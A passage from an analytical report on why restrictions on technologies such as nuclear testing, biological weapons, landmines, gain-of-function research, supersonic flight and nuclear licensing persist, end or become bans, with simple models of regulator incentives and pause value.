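The first pause in nuclear testing began in the autumn of 1958 and lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The Soviets carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at around 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet Union broke the pause.

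Tests on that scale take months to prepare, so the Soviets must have been getting ready during the negotiations in Geneva. Nothing in the moratorium prevented this. Cleobury (2024), writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that a nuclear test would be an obvious breach of a moratorium but secret preparation for one would not. Eisenhower had also weakened the pause at the end of 1959, when he declared the United States free to resume testing after giving notice.

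Verification was one of the main obstacles to a permanent treaty. In 1959 American scientists calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique known as decoupling, could greatly weaken the seismic signal. The Soviets accused the West of wanting inspections in order to spy, and the two sides never agreed on how many to allow. Both sides were also designing new warheads for their missiles, so testing still had military value.

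The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because they were the hardest to detect without inspectors. Testing moved underground and continued for decades.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

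In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. For about two decades, anyone judging by the Biological Weapons Convention alone would have concluded that work on these weapons had slowed, although the country with the largest programme had not slowed its own.

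The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. President Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that the country's nuclear weapons already deterred attack. They also worried that the programme would encourage poorer countries to copy a cheap weapon. When the United States later learned how badly the Soviets had violated the convention, it pressed Moscow for visits to the suspected sites but did not restart its own programme.

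This case is hard to explain if governments always match a rival. Both superpowers had thousands of nuclear warheads and neither could inspect the other, yet only the United States stopped its biological weapons programme. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed the Americans were cheating too, which would have raised their estimate of *r*. They also seem to have believed biological weapons would be useful in a war, whereas Nixon's advisers mostly did not.

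### Leaving the landmine treaty

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 countries joined, though Russia, China and the United States did not. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving because of the growing threat from Russia and Belarus, and Finland announced a similar plan in April. All five gave formal notice that summer, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026, after the treaty's six-month notice period.

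These countries had kept the ban for years even though Russia, their large neighbour, had never signed it. Finland joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its neighbours thought an attack on them was more likely. Mines are also cheap and useful to a small army defending a long land border.

Ukraine announced its withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty in June 2025. The treaty doesn't let a country at war leave until the fighting ends, so Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending its obligations, a step the treaty doesn't provide for. That rule was supposed to protect the ban during war, when countries most want mines, but it did not do so here.

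Most other members have stayed. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to keep the ban. So far the withdrawals have been concentrated in one region, among countries that fear the Russian army.

### Does security always win?

The table compares these cases with the second pause in nuclear testing, which began in 1991. The entries under military value describe what the government seems to have believed at the time.

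| Case | Could a rival check? | Military value | Did the government think it had enough without it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hydrogen bomb, 1950 | A test, probably; research, no | Disputed | Most advisers did; Truman went ahead | Built |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Poorly, if underground | High | No | Resumed after three years |
| Soviet biological weapons after 1972 | No | High | No | Continued in secret |
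| US biological weapons after 1969 | No | Low | Yes | Not restarted |
| Landmines on NATO's eastern border, 2025 | Partly | High | No | Five countries left the treaty |
| Nuclear tests by the major powers since the 1990s | Yes, except for very small ones | Low | Yes | No confirmed resumption |

Military value best distinguishes the slowdowns that persist from those that fade. Verification helps but isn't always necessary, since the United States gave up biological weapons without being able to check on other countries. Explanations based on military value can be circular, because it is easy to call a weapon useless after a government has given it up. The biological weapons case is more convincing than most because Nixon's advisers wrote down their doubts about the weapons' usefulness before he gave them up.

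A government can also give up a weapon because it feels safer. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the war on its borders wound down and the Cold War ended. International inspectors later checked its account. Rivals can also agree to limits when each has enough weapons to destroy the other. Hatz describes the argument that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were both vulnerable and each saw a benefit in stopping the spread of the bomb.

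Restraint on nuclear testing has lasted largely because the main powers had less need to test. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests and China about 45. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, agreed that if the United States resumed full testing, other countries would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. Breaking the moratorium could therefore reduce the leading country's advantage. RSIS's paper adds that refraining from tests has become an international norm, which makes it more politically damaging to be the first to resume. *The Korea Times* counts more than 2,000 tests since 1945 but fewer than twelve in the past three decades.

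On 30 October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) explains that it was unclear what he meant, since the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads and he could have been referring to missiles. The energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin told his officials to draw up proposals for a possible Russian test.

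The legal barriers to nuclear testing have weakened. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023, and the treaty now lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Trump has accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) concludes that the voluntary moratorium is now in question too. At the end of August 2026, however, the UN was still warning that testing could resume.

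The old problem of decoupling has also come back. The United States recently set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the aim was to improve detection of the kind of test that China is alleged to be conducting. *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (MK, 2026) adds that the team used radioactive tracers and a wide range of sensors. Better detection would make the moratorium easier to trust if it found nothing, but finding a Chinese test would greatly strengthen the case of American officials who want to resume testing.

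## Restrictions based on risk and restrictions based on moral objection

Some people support restricting a technology because they fear the harm it could do, and others because they think it is wrong however safe it is. Evidence of safety can persuade the first group to drop their support, but it doesn't address the moral objection. How long the restriction lasts therefore depends partly on whether the moral opponents can keep it in place on their own.

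Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose. A risk-management moratorium gives people time to measure a danger and learn to control it. A principled-conflict moratorium is a partial victory for people who object to the activity itself but lack the votes for a ban. A bargaining moratorium stops rivals from doing something tempting while they negotiate.

| Type | Who supports it | What it needs to succeed | Clearest cases |
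|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Outsiders, and often the researchers or firms it restricts | Room to study the danger, and an ending that outsiders trust | Recombinant DNA, enhanced viruses |
| Principled conflict | Moral opponents and allies with other motives, but probably never the people it restricts | No shared test: opponents want it to last and everyone else wants it to end | US embryo research |
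| Bargaining | Only the parties to the negotiation | Terms fair enough for all to comply, and enough time to reach a deal | Nuclear tests, Antarctic territorial claims |

Bargaining moratoria can last a long time even if no one thinks the activity is dangerous or wrong. By the 1940s, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of their claims overlapped. A 1959 treaty left the existing claims alone but barred new or larger ones, so countries no longer had a reason to build bases just to strengthen a claim. A bargain can also last because the parties can't agree on what should replace it. In 1994, the countries negotiating world trade rules suspended one kind of complaint about intellectual property for five years, and they were still renewing the suspension in 2015.

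### Mixed coalitions

Suppose 60 out of 100 delegates support a restriction, 30 because they think the activity is dangerous and 30 because they think it is wrong. A study then convinces the first group that it is safe. Only 30 delegates still want the restriction, so it ends if a simple majority can lift it. If lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes, those 30 can keep it in place indefinitely.

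In 1982, opponents of whaling won a vote for a moratorium on commercial hunting with arguments about extinction, uncertain population counts and cruelty. In 1990 the whaling commission's scientists concluded that whalers could sustainably hunt some stocks under quotas. Member countries refused to lift the moratorium until there were procedures to enforce the quotas. The chairman of the scientific committee resigned, and talks on the procedures later stalled, leaving the moratorium in place.

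Moral opponents usually need allies to get a moratorium adopted, which gives them a reason to talk about risk. They are also hard to tell apart from people who do fear harm but want more certainty than any study could provide. Herzog and Parson think the two groups have much the same effect. A useful test is to ask opponents what finding would change their minds. If they can't name one, more research is unlikely to end the dispute, though it may win over their allies.

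### Recombinant DNA

The scientists who used recombinant DNA raised the alarm themselves. After a conference in June 1973, its organisers asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the risks. The committee of a dozen scientists called for the pause of July 1974. Some researchers thought the danger exaggerated but complied. They also had an interest in acting before outsiders imposed something stricter.

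Scientists at the Asilomar meeting in February 1975 could agree on safety rules quickly because laboratories that handled dangerous germs already had many of the necessary methods. Two types of experiment stayed off limits: those using DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and those using more than ten litres of culture.

NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976, rather than binding regulations, so that it could act fast and change the rules later. The guidelines covered only federally funded research, but most private biotechnology firms adopted them too, partly to avoid tighter limits proposed in Congress. Within months NIH began revising them, as evidence grew that scientists had overestimated the risks. Researchers have since done millions of these experiments without a hazardous incident.

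The guidelines have lasted far longer than the pause. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them, after nearly fifty years, with a policy that would cover all biohazards but impose fewer administrative requirements on low-risk research.

### Enhanced viruses

The dispute over enhanced viruses also began with a voluntary pause, but has continued for fourteen years. In 2012 the influenza researchers said they were stopping "to provide time to explain the public health benefits of this work", to describe their safety measures and to let governments review their policies. The pause did not require them to show that the experiments were safe. Many people thought a small circle of insiders had dominated the debate that followed, and the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson accused many influenza scientists of using the pause to justify themselves.

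The Obama administration's 2014 pause was due to end once the government had assessed the risks and adopted a new policy. Officials expected this to take a year, but it took just over three. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added an extra review for risky grants, according to *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). Counting this ending lowers the earlier estimate of the share of restrictions that last more than 13 years from 54 to 49 percent.

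In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued two days later, said the agency would accept no new applications for such work and intended to suspend existing funding. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the existing oversight policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but the office took 441 days.

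The new policy, approved on 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for the dangerous research instead of suspending it. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), it can apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on a list of pathogens. The prohibited work includes making an agent more transmissible if this could do serious harm to society. Borderline projects can still receive funding if an independent body finds that they fall outside the definition.

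NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end once agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists, with deadlines in October and November 2026. Some suspended projects may then resume, but the pause on the prohibited experiments has become a ban on federal funding. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and says it covers experiments like those that led to the 2012 pause. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

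The disputes over recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research are both mainly about risk, but evidence has settled only the first, partly because it involved far more experiments. If *N* experiments pass without an accident, the highest accident rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence is about 3/*N*. After a million recombinant DNA experiments, that is three in a million. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research affected only about two dozen experiments. Even if all of them had gone safely, the accident rate could still have been as high as 12 percent.

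An escaped virus could start a pandemic, so people reasonably demand a much lower accident rate than they would for ordinary laboratory work. A good safety record also provides little evidence about whether someone might make such a virus on purpose.

### Human cloning

In 1997, ten days after Scottish scientists announced they had cloned Dolly the sheep, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. He asked private researchers to hold off too, and gave an ethics commission ninety days to report. The commission called cloning a child "morally unacceptable", but its members had trouble agreeing on the ethics, so they based their case mainly on health risks to the child. They recommended a law banning the practice for three to five years.

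This left the restriction with a weak official justification, because the commission's main argument would disappear if cloning became safe, while most of the public's objections would remain. Herzog and Parson therefore expected more conflict as the science advanced. Ten years later, there is still no confirmed birth of a cloned child, perhaps because few people want to have one.

The coalition against cloning also split over what to prohibit. In 1998 a scientist announced that he would clone humans before Congress could stop him, and senators proposed making it a crime to create any human embryo with the Dolly technique. The bill would have banned this for medical research as well as for producing babies. Drug companies and medical organisations campaigned against it, arguing that the voluntary moratoria and the FDA's powers were enough, and Senate opponents blocked it. Narrower laws can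 cover too little, because scientists can develop new techniques that the wording doesn't include.

### Radioactive waste at sea

In 1978, Greenpeace started campaigning against dumping radioactive waste at sea. It won the support of Spain, the Nordic countries and several Pacific islands, which did not dump waste and worried about their coasts. When governments adopted a moratorium in 1983, Greenpeace pointed out that dumping raised moral and social issues as well as environmental ones.

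After the 1985 assessment was inconclusive, governments asked a new panel to study the "scientific, political, legal, economic, and social dimensions" of dumping. This made the condition for lifting the restriction much harder to meet, because a finding that the waste did little damage would no longer be enough.

Meanwhile, dumping became more troublesome for the countries that wanted to continue. Britain planned to ignore the moratorium, but its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. Japan and the United States came to support a permanent ban. In October 1993 Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons in the Sea of Japan, and a month later the treaty's members voted for the ban. Five countries abstained, including Russia, Britain and France, but none voted against. Russia accepted the ban only in 2005, after Japan promised aid for a plant to process the waste on land.

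Britain, France and Japan obeyed the ban but called it a needless concession to public fear. They may have been right about the science, since the panel found no evidence of significant harm. But they could dispose of the waste in other ways, so they gave up fairly little by complying. In 1983, the number of governments still determined to dump would have predicted the outcome better than a forecast of the panel's findings.

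### Are restrictions on new activities less stable?

Herzog and Parson suggest that a moratorium on an activity that faces moral opposition may be less stable if the activity is new, because scientific progress can change what the activity involves and what people object to about it. Stopping an established practice such as whaling is harder, but doing so disrupts the industry behind it and changes what people regard as normal.

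The fourteen restrictions in the survival estimate allow a rough test of this claim. The table includes the 2017 end of the virus funding pause and lists the dumping moratorium as never lifted.

| Activity | Restrictions | Lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Established: nuclear tests (twice), dumping, whaling | 4 | 1 |
| New, with opposition mainly about risk: recombinant DNA, H5N1, enhanced viruses | 3 | 3 |
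| Other new activities: embryo research (three times), cloning, GM crops, Antarctic mining, supersonic flight | 7 | 3 |

Six of the ten restrictions on new activities ended, compared with one of the four on established activities. If newness made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about 28 percent of the time. Much of the gap comes from the three restrictions based mainly on risk. Without them, three of the seven restrictions on new activities ended, compared with one of the four on established activities, which is very weak support for the claim.

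Restrictions on new activities seem more likely to return after they end. American embryo research lost federal funding in 1974, 1980 and the mid-1990s, and work on enhanced viruses stopped in 2012, 2014 and 2025. Whether a restriction returns may depend partly on whether the activity's opponents accepted the reasons for ending it, and many critics of the virus research did not.

### When waiting teaches enough

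A pause based on risk makes sense only if people learn enough from it or use the time to make the technology safer. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm and a regulator that don't know whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. They can learn by waiting or by using the technology on a larger scale. Waiting delays the benefits, but scaling up is risky because the firm can't scale back down. Compared with society, the firm cares more about the gains or less about the harms.

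The economists conclude that the regulator should set an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that changes as information arrives. The cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. If a firm stays below the cap even though it is less cautious than the regulator, it probably knows something that makes going slower worthwhile for society too. The policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm knows, and the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later.

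A simpler calculation shows when a complete stop is worthwhile. Let *h* be the probability that the technology is harmful, *H* the irreversible harm it would then do, and *B* its yearly benefit if it is safe. Let *k* be the probability that a year of waiting reveals the danger if there is one. Another year of waiting pays when

*h* × *k* × *H* > (1 − *h*) × *B*

Suppose *h* starts at 10 percent, *H* is $500 billion and *B* is $10 billion. Waiting a year costs $9 billion in expected benefits, so it is worthwhile if *k* is above 18 percent. If *k* is 30 percent, waiting is worthwhile at first, but each year without bad news makes harm less likely, which raises the value of *k* needed to justify waiting again.

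| Years waited without bad news | Probability of harm | *k* needed to justify another year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | 7% | 26% |
| 2 | 5% | 37% |

With *k* at 30 percent, the pause should end after two years. If the restriction also stopped the research that could reveal the danger, *k* might be only 5 percent, and even a one-year pause would not be worthwhile.

None of this applies to moral opponents, who would keep the restriction even if *h* were zero. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the firm and society agree on which outcomes are good and differ only in how much weight they give them. The model also has only one firm, so it does not cover rivals that might go ahead while that firm waits.

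### Reading an exit condition

The wording of an exit condition matters less than who decides whether it holds, and whether the necessary work can continue in the meantime.

| Restriction | Exit condition | Who judged it | Could the necessary work continue? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Hazards evaluated or contained | Mostly scientists | Yes | Mostly lifted after seven months |
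| H5N1, 2012 | Time to explain the work and review policies | The researchers themselves | Yes | Lifted after a year, then a wider federal pause |
| Enhanced viruses, 2014 | A risk assessment and a new federal policy | The government | Yes | Lifted after three years |
| Dumping, 1983 | An expert assessment, later much broader | Treaty members | Yes | Became a ban after ten years |
| Embryo research, 1980 | Approval of each project by an ethics board | A board that had lost its charter and funding | No | Lifted after thirteen years |

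Researchers who decide for themselves whether the condition for ending a pause has been met can end it quickly. A government or treaty body has more authority, but it may be slow or change the question it was meant to settle. The 2014 virus pause and the writing of the 2026 policy both took more than three times as long as officials had planned. Two cases are limited evidence, but a government's estimate of how long its own process will take is probably best treated as a minimum.

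Scientists could study how to contain recombinant DNA and viruses without doing the most dangerous experiments, but that isn't always possible. Learning about the risks of solar geoengineering, for example, would require some outdoor tests, so a moratorium that demanded proof of safety but banned all such tests could become permanent.

The moratorium on mining in Antarctica has an unusual exit clause. After fifty years, a country can propose rules to allow mining. If the rules have not taken effect within three years, any member may withdraw from the agreement and start mining two years later. The United States insisted on this clause, while environmental groups wanted a complete ban. Herzog and Parson suggest that a stricter moratorium might not survive the discovery of a valuable deposit.

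## Why precautionary rules tend to accumulate

A slowdown can outlast the reasons for it because a restriction stays until someone makes the effort to remove it, even when the danger turns out to be smaller than people feared. Agencies tend to add safety rules after incidents and seldom remove them, a pattern known as the regulatory ratchet.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added precautionary rules after the accident at Three Mile Island. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) describes how the NRC demanded more documents to show that builders were following safe practices. Companies developed quality assurance programmes in response, and in the same period the NRC began stationing its own inspectors at construction sites. Once a firm has paid for the staff and paperwork that a rule requires, it gains less from repeal,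 and may be glad that new competitors have to pay too. Anyone who wants to drop the rule also has to argue that nothing will go wrong, whereas the people who introduced it could point to the accident.

Rules can accumulate even if an agency removes some of them. If each year it adds ten rules and removes 2 percent of those it has, the total grows until it reaches 500, when removals match additions. Removing 4 percent a year instead would lower that total to 250.

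### A regulator with more to lose than to gain

Korzekwa argues in his essay for AI Impacts that the public blames regulators for approving something harmful, but gives them little credit for approving something good and doesn't hold them to account for refusing something good. He offers this as an explanation but hasn't measured it, and he isn't sure whether anyone designed the system this way.

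Suppose a regulator loses 20 units of reputation for approving something harmful, gains 1 for approving something good, and loses nothing by refusing. If the probability of harm is *h*, approval is worth

(1 − *h*) × 1 − *h* × 20 = 1 − 21*h*

This is positive only when *h* is below 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent. Suppose the harm to society would be five times as large as the benefit. Approval would then be worthwhile for society whenever *h* is below 1 in 6, or 16.7 percent, so the regulator refuses every worthwhile project with a risk between those two figures.

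More generally, if *c* is the credit, *b* the blame and *d* the cost to the regulator of refusing, the regulator approves when

*h* < (*c* + *d*) / (*c* + *b*)

| Reform | Credit | Blame | Cost of refusing | Approves if risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 | 0 | 4.8% |
| Double the credit | 2 | 20 | 0 | 9.1% |
| Halve the blame | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9.1% |
| Quadruple the credit | 4 | 20 | 0 | 16.7% |
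| Cut the blame by three-quarters | 1 | 5 | 0 | 16.7% |
| Make refusal costly | 1 | 20 | 2.5 | 16.7% |
| Make refusal very costly | 1 | 20 | 6 | 33.3% |

A modest reform leaves the regulator much too cautious, and a drastic one makes it too lax. Governments can't easily control how much the public blames an official after a disaster, so they usually try to make refusing less attractive to officials, for example with deadlines.

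Officials may not want to remove an old rule even if it does nothing, because an accident could still happen soon after the repeal, and people would probably blame whoever repealed the rule. With the same 20 units of blame if there is an accident and 1 unit of credit if there isn't, an official can expect more blame than credit for repealing a useless rule when the chance of such an accident is above 4.8 percent.

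Regulators sometimes relax precautionary rules. NIH relaxed its guidelines on recombinant DNA about two and a half years after issuing them. The guidelines were easier to change than binding regulations would have been. NIH also funded the research, so it gained more from successful work than a pure safety regulator would have.

### Keeping radiation "as low as reasonably achievable"

Some rules can become stricter without a new incident. US nuclear plants have to keep radiation doses below legal limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which means reducing them further wherever the cost is reasonable. The standard is associated with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at very low doses. Under this model, giving 10,000 people one millisievert each causes as many cancers as giving 100 people 100 millisieverts each.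 A plant therefore never reaches a dose that is clearly low enough.

The effect on costs depends on what "reasonably" means. If regulators put a fixed dollar value on each unit of dose avoided, a plant can stop when the next reduction would cost more than that. If "reasonably" means whatever the plant can afford, any saving from a cheaper design may go into further dose reductions instead of making nuclear power cheaper. The NRC has published dollar values for avoided doses, which should in principle prevent this.

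Korzekwa's impression is that scientists don't generally favour the NRC's radiation models, but a 2006 review by the US National Academies supported the linear no-threshold model. The predicted effect of a very small dose is hard to detect among the cancers people get anyway, so new data are unlikely to settle the matter soon.

### Did safety rules make reactors expensive?

Nuclear construction is the main test of how much harm accumulating rules can do. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs, which exclude interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors ever built. Costs rose rapidly in the United States, rose much less in many other countries, and fell in some places and periods. They concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". If they are right,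 something about the United States made its reactors expensive, and its safety rules are an obvious possible cause.

Reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had median overnight costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* draws on these figures to blame the increases on new safety requirements that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed on half-built plants. The comparison probably exaggerates the accident's effect, because the slowest projects were the most likely to be unfinished when it happened. Costs had also been rising for years before the accident.

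Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that South Korea was the only country where costs seemed to fall in the modern era. The Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility, and nobody had independently audited them. Some of the other declines involved small demonstration reactors from the 1950s and early 1960s, whose costs are a poor guide to those of the much larger reactors that utilities ordered later.

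Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, also distrusted the Korean data. In their own set of 180 reactors, more than 97 percent had gone over budget, and the average overrun was 117 percent, compared with 13 percent for thermal power plants and 1 percent for solar farms. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, answered that their critics were confusing the trend in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final costs. This is a fair objection, since a reactor can be cheaper than the one before it and still exceed its budget. But their case for falling costs in recent decades relies heavily on South Korea.

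Both replies also criticized the omission of interest. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of US plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 percent for those begun in the mid-1970s. That change would have raised the total by 86 percent even if the overnight cost had stayed the same. Interest rates account for some of this, but so do delays, including those caused by rules that changed during construction. Leaving out interest therefore hides part of the cost of a ratchet.

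### Rising costs in France

France had few of the conditions that make rules accumulate, but its reactors still became more expensive. *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler 2012) describes stable regulation, a single state-owned utility and no effective public opposition. France built 58 reactors in six series, taking an average of 76 months per reactor, compared with 108 months in a sample of American reactors.

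| Series | Reactors | Built | Average months to build | Cost per kilowatt, 1998 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 1971–79 | 63 | 4,900 |
| CP1 | 18 | 1974–85 | 65 | 5,500 |
| CP2 | 10 | 1976–87 | 67 | 6,500 |
| P4 | 8 | 1977–86 | 78 | 6,900 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1979–93 | 90 | 8,400 |
| N4 | 4 | 1984–99 | 126 | 11,000–13,300 |

Grubler estimated these costs from national spending and construction schedules because France did not publish figures for each reactor, but the rise is too large for estimation error to explain.

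Grubler blames the rise in French costs on bigger reactors, the replacement of a proven American design with French versions, and schedules that the utility stretched after 1981 because it had ordered too many plants. The last series had an entirely new design, which made earlier experience less useful. He thinks better safety features contributed little. In an earlier report, *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000* (2009), he acknowledged that the official reasons for the new design included lessons from Three Mile Island, but he found it more plausible that the state nuclear agency wanted to regain its influence. French costs more than doubled without a ratchet, but American costs rose far more, and safety rules may explain some of the difference.

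### How much of the American rise came from safety rules

Manufacturers usually expect costs to fall and reliability to rise as they build more units, an effect called learning by doing. Planners assume that nuclear costs will fall by 1 to 10 percent each time total capacity doubles. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied 107 American plants and found that costs rose by 115 percent per doubling. Splitting the plants by design made little difference. In three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

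Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs, such as engineering services and supervision, accounted for 72 percent of the increase in the cost of one standard design. The government database behind this figure lists several causes for the rise in indirect costs, including new safety rules, constant design changes, rework and low morale.

To separate these causes, the researchers studied the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 percent of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with construction, another 30 percent to research and design changes, and most of the rest to workers becoming less productive for other reasons. In a survey at six plants, for example, missing materials and tools caused 27 percent of unproductive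 time.

The share for safety rules could well be higher, because safety was one aim of the redesign that made the steel shell five times thicker, and the rules may also have caused some of the lost productivity. The share could be lower elsewhere in the plant, since the building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of the total in 1976 and 1987. The researchers also had to use judgement to decide which cause each change belonged to.

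We can still use their estimate to see what repeal might achieve. If costs have risen to *m* times their old level, and rules caused a share *s* of the increase, then undoing the rules' effect would cut today's cost by

*s* × (1 − 1/*m*)

With *s* at one-third, the saving is 17 percent if *m* is 2, and it can't exceed a third however large *m* is. AI Impacts says safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build, which would imply a saving of 90 percent, far more than Eash-Gates and colleagues' results support.

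### The ban on supersonic flight

In 1964 the FAA and the Air Force repeatedly flew jets over Oklahoma City to show that sonic booms were harmless. According to Reason's *Trump's FAA Moves To End the 50-Year Ban on Domestic Supersonic Flight* (2026), the booms broke windows, frightened residents and set off the backlash that led to the US ban on civil supersonic flight over land.

The FAA's 1973 rule on supersonic flight restricts speed, although the harm came from noise. If the agency had limited noise instead, the first aircraft quiet enough to comply could have flown at supersonic speed without a rule change. Because the rule restricts speed, someone had to persuade the agency to rewrite it.

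In February 2025 the start-up Boom Supersonic announced that its XB-1 test aircraft had flown faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. The flight used Mach cutoff, an effect in which shock waves bend upwards as they pass into warmer air below. The effect depends on the weather and works only at speeds slightly above that of sound. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to lift its ban on supersonic flights over land. In March 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to lift the ban, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026).

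The FAA's proposal would allow supersonic flight if the boom's pressure at ground level is at most 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom peaked at 1.94, nearly eighteen times as high. Operators could propose their own ways of showing compliance. The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) notes that the FAA calls the proposal only the first step. A supersonic airliner would also need new noise standards for take-off and landing. The agency hopes to finish both sets of rules by mid-2027, so removing the ban would take about two years even with a president's support.

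Lifting the ban may not bring back supersonic travel. Concorde needed heavy subsidies even with round-trip tickets at $7,000. Boom has reported 130 orders and preorders from airlines, but airlines also reserved 122 of the American supersonic airliners that Congress stopped funding in 1971. The ban did not block all research, because the FAA could authorise test flights, as it did for the XB-1.

### Reforming nuclear licensing

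Congress began loosening nuclear licensing well before the current push. In 2019 it told the NRC to write rules suited to new kinds of reactor. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 reduced licensing fees and offered prizes for new technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). The act also required the NRC to change its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In the regulator model, this is an attempt to raise *c*, the credit for approving something good.

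President Trump's May 2025 order went further, as POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) explains. It told the NRC to rewrite all its regulations within 18 months and to weigh economic and security benefits alongside safety. The agency must also decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on applications to keep existing plants open within 12. If it misses these deadlines, it can lose some of the fees it charges applicants, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). This raises *d*, the cost of refusing, or at least of delaying.

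| Date in 2026 | Change | Did it come from the 2025 order? |
|---|---|---|
| March | New licensing system for advanced reactors, known as Part 53 | No, from the 2019 law |
| April | Fewer environmental reviews for routine decisions | No |
| July | Proposal for 17 reforms to licensing, oversight and siting | Yes |
| October | Applicants can reuse data from federal demonstration reactors | Yes |
| November | Stricter deadlines for contested licensing hearings | Yes |

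Two of these changes would probably have happened without the order. The NRC had proposed the April rule in July 2024, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026). The October rule was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC finalised under the order, seventeen months after Trump signed it.

The largest reform is running late. The order set a deadline of 23 November 2026, but POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) says that the agency has also dropped plans to limit representation by non-lawyers at hearings and to make objectors argue the merits of their case before it agreed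 to hear them.

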